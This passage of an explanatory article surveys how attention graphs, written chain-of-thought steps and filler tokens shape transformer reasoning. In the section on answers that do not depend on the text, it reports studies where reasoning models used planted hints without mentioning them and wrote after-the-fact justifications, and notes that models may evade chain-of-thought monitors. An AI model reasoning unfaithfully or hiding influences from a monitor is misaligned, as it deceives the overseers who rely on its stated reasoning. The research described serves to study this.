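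They also trained a graph Transformer to recognise wrong answers from the graphs. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than Llama-3's own yes-or-no judgments of its answers, the only alternative tested.

Guo and colleagues analyzed the model's answers to 667 questions with a mixture of helpful and irrelevant passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the contributions ran between the words of the question, especially in the first eight layers. When it was wrong, more ran directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They interpret the pattern in the wrong answers as the model picking up passages that resemble the question before it has worked out what the question asks.

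They tested this by changing the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied the weights between question words by 1.5 and the weights on retrieved text by 0.5. In later layers, they strengthened the connections between the question and the text the model had written so far. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They had chosen these changes based on the same questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. Because the experiment changed attention directly, it supports the view that the distribution of attention affects the answer and doesn't just correlate with it.

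### Same shape, different answer

Even a perfect measure of shape couldn't always tell a right chain of facts from a wrong one. For example, the prompt with the facts A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F asks for the letter two steps from A, and we again assume that each fact occupies one token. In a correct run, the last token attends to A→B in one layer and to B→C in the next, and the answer is C. In a wrong run, it attends to D→E and then to E→F, and the answer is F. If the other tokens attend only to themselves, each layer's graph has a single edge between two tokens in both runs. Renumbering the tokens turns one run's graphs into the other's, so the eigenvalues are the same. The first run is correct because its edges reach the right facts, but the Fiedler value doesn't depend on which facts the edges reach. The high-frequency share might differ, but only because it also depends on the tokens' states.

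So when the shape of an attention graph correlates with correctness in real models, the correlation must come from something that tends to accompany errors, such as unfamiliar wording or attention that settles too early on the wrong passage. The shape can be a useful signal even if the correlation is unexplained. For example, a program that picks one of 16 proofs only needs a signal that is better than random, because Lean can check the choice. Relying on the signal is risky when nobody checks the result, because it misses errors that occur without these features. Noël found invalid proofs of this kind, which the models processed as smoothly as valid ones.

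An explanation of how a model reached its answer has to include predictions about particular steps. The Dallas experiment tested such a prediction by replacing the model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California". A similar test for a proof would replace the representation of one intermediate result and check whether only the steps that depend on it change. Guo and colleagues' intervention and the one that weakens sinks raise accuracy over hundreds of questions by shifting attention in many heads at once, so they don't show how the model reached any single answer.

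## Writing the steps out: generated text as new nodes

The graphs so far mostly describe a single forward pass over a finished prompt. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token it produces becomes a new node in the next pass, with edges from itself and every earlier token. If a model adds five tokens to the nine-token prompt "A leads to B, B leads to C", the token graph grows from 45 edges to 105.

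Each new node also goes through all the layers. If a two-layer model answers immediately, the longest chain of dependent computation is two layers. If it writes five tokens first, the last prompt token goes through two layers to produce the first written token, which goes through two layers to produce the second, and so on until the fifth produces the answer. That makes 6 × 2 = 12 layers in sequence. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens, the longest dependent chain is (*T* + 1) × *L* layers.

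A new token has access to the model's earlier internal vectors as well as the words before it, and these vectors can contain results that the model never wrote down. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines written reasoning so that each step can attend to all of these vectors.

These internal connections only lead upward, however. Layer 2 of a new token reads what layer 1 produced at earlier tokens, but layer 1 can't read from layer 2. A path that stays inside the model therefore crosses at most *L* layers, however many tokens it visits. For a chain of dependent steps that needs more than *L* layers, the model must write an intermediate result as a token, which it can then process starting at layer 1. This passes on little information, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal vector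 has thousands of numbers.

### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal asked which problems a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if the number of written tokens may grow with the input length *n*:

| Written tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot decide whether one node of a directed graph leads to another |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
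| About *n* | Can follow any finite-state machine, which reads a text symbol by symbol and remembers one of a fixed number of states |
| About *n*² | Can decide whether one node leads to another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Can solve exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time |

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing out steps lets Transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably could not solve otherwise.

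In the proof, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. To take the next step, the model needs the symbol at the machine's current position, which the machine may have written many steps earlier. For example, if the machine starts at position 0 and moves right, right and left, it is back at position 1, where it was two steps earlier. The model adds up the moves to find the current position, attends to the most recent earlier step at that position, and copies the symbol written at that step.

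Attention computes averages, not sums, which makes it harder to track the position. If a move right counts as 1 and a move left as −1, the average is 1 after one move right and 1/3 after right, right and left, although the position is the same. The model can solve this by also computing 1 divided by the number of moves. This gives the pairs (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3), which point in the same direction, so normalisation makes them equal. Merrill and Sabharwal use a slightly longer vector for the same purpose.

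Their construction assumes a modified normalisation and an idealised form of attention that divides the weight equally among selected tokens. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a more recent proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the model can write without limit.

Written steps add power, and proving this doesn't require any unproved conjecture about complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds show that a Transformer that answers immediately can do only roughly quadratic-time computation, and some polynomial-time problems provably need longer. But the claim that connectivity is one of the problems that require written steps does depend on an unproved conjecture. A quadratic number of steps is also a lot of text, on the order of a million tokens for a 1,000-token description of a graph.

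### A one-layer model that learns to find paths

A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that gradient descent does find them for the tree task. Their model has a single layer, so it has to write out the steps from the goal towards the root, which the six-layer model of Brinkmann and colleagues computed inside one forward pass.

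Each edge of the tree is one token with two halves, the parent and the child. One attention head is enough to write the path from goal to root. At each step, it finds the edge whose child is the current node, and that edge's parent becomes the new current node.

To write the path from root to goal, the model first writes the climb and then reverses it, which takes two heads and twice as many steps. In the earlier example, the path from the root to the goal is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9:

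| Step | The last token attends to | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edge 5→9 in the prompt | 9, 5 |
| 2 | edge 2→5 in the prompt | 5, 2 |
| 3 | edge 8→2 in the prompt | 2, 8 |
| 4 | edge 4→8 in the prompt | 8, 4 |
| 5 | its own step 4 | 4, 8 |
| 6 | its own step 3 | 8, 2 |
| 7 | its own step 2 | 2, 5 |
| 8 | its own step 1 | 5, 9 |

The first head always finds a token whose second half is the current node and copies it with the halves swapped. Node 8, for example, is the second half of both the edge 4→8 and the written step "2, 8", so the head must use the current stage to choose between them. Every token therefore carries a stage mark, and the head gives more weight to tokens whose mark differs from the current one. These are the edges in the prompt during the climb and the steps the model has written on the way down. The second head controls the mark and switches it when the current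 node is the root.

Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting with all trainable parameters at zero, reaches these rules. As training continues, each node's score with itself keeps growing, while the scores between different nodes stay small. The rules also work on trees of other shapes. Yang and colleagues trained on trees in which every node above the bottom level had two children and tested on 1,024 random trees with up to three children per node. The test error approached zero.

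The model is much simpler than a real Transformer. It has no MLPs, residual connections or normalisation, and training changes only the matrices that compute the attention scores. Each edge arrives in a single token, so the model doesn't need the extra layer usually needed to gather a fact into one token. It also appends its raw output vector to the input, whereas a language model appends a word from its vocabulary. The training examples contain the complete climb, so the theorem doesn't show whether a model would learn to write the path backwards without such examples.

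### Written search on larger graphs

Unlike a climb up a tree, a search in the graphs of Saparov and colleagues can branch, so the model has to choose a branch and keep track of what it has already explored. Their small models still struggled with larger graphs when trained to write out the search steps. Writing more steps raises the limit on depth but doesn't make each step more reliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a 100-step chain are right only about 37% of the time.

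Large reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, can recover from some of their errors. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 reasoning texts that five models, three of them reasoning models, wrote about mathematics, science and debating topics. It found 2,514 patterns typical of depth-first search, in which a model assumes one option, explores it and then tries another. The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per text on average. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original step was right 64% of the time and the correction was right 84% of the time.

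This shows that large models search by writing out steps, but not how large a graph they can search this way. Long chains remain hard even when models write out the steps, as the Prolog proofs showed.

### Reasoning drawn as a graph of sentences

Token graphs of long reasoning are too large to read, so researchers have started to draw graphs with sentences as nodes instead. One way to find the edges is to have language models read the text. Lee and colleagues had them mark which earlier steps each step uses and for what purpose, such as drawing a conclusion or checking a result. Each step had between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges on average. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no path to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one. The automatic edges had an F1 score of 0.65 against graphs drawn by people.

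*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also has a language model read the text, and gives each edge a type and a strength from 0 to 10.

Such graphs show what the text presents as support. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead used three methods to measure what the model depends on. They studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, that a reasoning model with about 14 billion parameters wrote for ten hard mathematics problems.

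The first method measures a sentence's effect by replacing it. The researchers let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it writes a replacement. From the second set, they keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the two distributions of final answers using the KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For example, with two possible answers, if the right one appears 80% of the time with the sentence and 20% without it, the sentence scores 0.83. The researchers also use these continuations to test whether a sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely, which gives edges between sentences.

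The second method looks for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" mostly attended to the same sentences, and removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

In the third method, the researchers cut edges by blocking all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measure how much the predictions change in each later sentence. Of the three methods, this one measures the closest thing to an edge in a graph, since it aims to measure only direct effects.

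Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but had less influence, probably because the plan had already determined which calculation would follow. An older method, which stops the model and forces it to answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. When the model turned to converting the number to decimal at sentence 13, its chance of reaching the right answer jumped. Cutting edges between sentences showed a link from sentence 12, where the model set out to recheck the 20, to sentence 43, where it found that the two results differ. Another link ran from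 sentence 43 to sentence 65, where it returned to the discrepancy. Sentence 66 explains the error.

The edges found by replacing sentences correlate only weakly with those found by blocking attention. The correlation averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention also puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

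Lee and colleagues checked whether the attention-cutting scores could predict the edges they had drawn from the text. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. Either the model's dependencies differ from those the text presents, or the scores are too noisy to show that they match.

### When the answer does not depend on the text

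The graph helps explain how written reasoning can be misleading. The token that produces the answer has edges from the written steps and from every token in the prompt. If the computation fits in one forward pass, the model can compute the answer directly from the prompt and write steps that justify it differently.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews two 2025 studies that found this behaviour. Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts and found that reasoning models often used them without saying so. In many settings, the models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though far more often in others. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models gave after-the-fact justifications for their answers to ordinary comparison questions, without any planted hint.

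Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured the gap at each step. A language model identified the smallest set of earlier steps that was enough to justify the new one. They then measured how much these supporting steps improved the model's prediction of the new step, and how much the rest of the earlier text improved it further. If the supporting steps contribute 4 units of information and the rest adds 1, the share from outside the supporting steps is 20%. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, this share averaged 18% and 20% on two sets of mathematics problems and 26% on questions that combine several facts.

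To test the measure, they secretly gave the model an answer and told it not to mention it. For the final answer alone, the share outside the stated support rose from 2.9–5.5% to 5.0–7.7%, depending on the dataset. A secret outline of the solution raised the share for the whole text, from 26% to 33% in the largest case. The measure therefore responds to hidden influence, but the share for the whole text was already 18–26% without any secret information. Some of that may be harmless, since a model also draws on earlier text for things like notation and phrasing.

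The share had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. For the same model, between 31% and 55% of the dependence also went into steps that never lead to the answer. Removing those steps and having the models answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

It is harder for a model to bypass written text when a problem needs more dependent steps than one forward pass can provide, because the longer chain has to go through written tokens. Emmons and colleagues make a similar argument, also cited by Brauer and colleagues, that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can't do without a chain of thought. This guarantee is limited because models are getting better at doing several steps in one pass, and a written word can carry information that its ordinary meaning does not reveal.

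### Blank tokens

Pause or filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, also add nodes, but they don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The next dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so no result returns to layer 1 through the text. With five dots, the two-layer model's longest chain is still two layers, compared with twelve for five written steps.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that the extra positions are still useful. They let each blank token stand for a gate or a wire in a logic circuit. For an AND gate with two inputs, two wire tokens each copy an input bit in one layer. In the next layer, the gate token adds the bits, and its MLP checks whether the sum is 2. Many gates can work in parallel, but each layer of the circuit takes two layers of the Transformer.

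With enough blank tokens, Transformers that use numbers of fixed precision can compute everything that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can, which they can't do without blanks. But for any number of layers, some Transformer with more layers can solve problems that one with that number can't, even if both have the same large number of blank tokens. In a small experiment, two-layer models learned to tell whether a text contained an odd number of 1s only when they had blank tokens.

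Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which use filler without special training. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains were much smaller on some other tasks, and filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected from the causal mask.

Without filler, the token that produces the answer attended directly to the question, with a weight of up to 16% in DeepSeek V3. With filler, that weight fell to 3 or 4% because the answer token attended to the dots instead, and the dots attended to the question and to one another. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, the researchers could read the first number from the early dots and the second from later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both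 numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

Replacing the stored keys and values at the dots with those from a similar system of equations tests whether the dots matter. The other system's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, and most of the other changes produced wrong answers. The dots therefore carry part of the computation, but not all of it.

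When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value became readable in its internal vectors just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of written steps, early values appeared in lower layers and late ones in higher layers, as in a single pass without filler. Although the text showed only dots, Brauer and colleagues could recover the intermediate values from the internal vectors in 82 to 94% of cases, on tasks chosen to have clear intermediate values.
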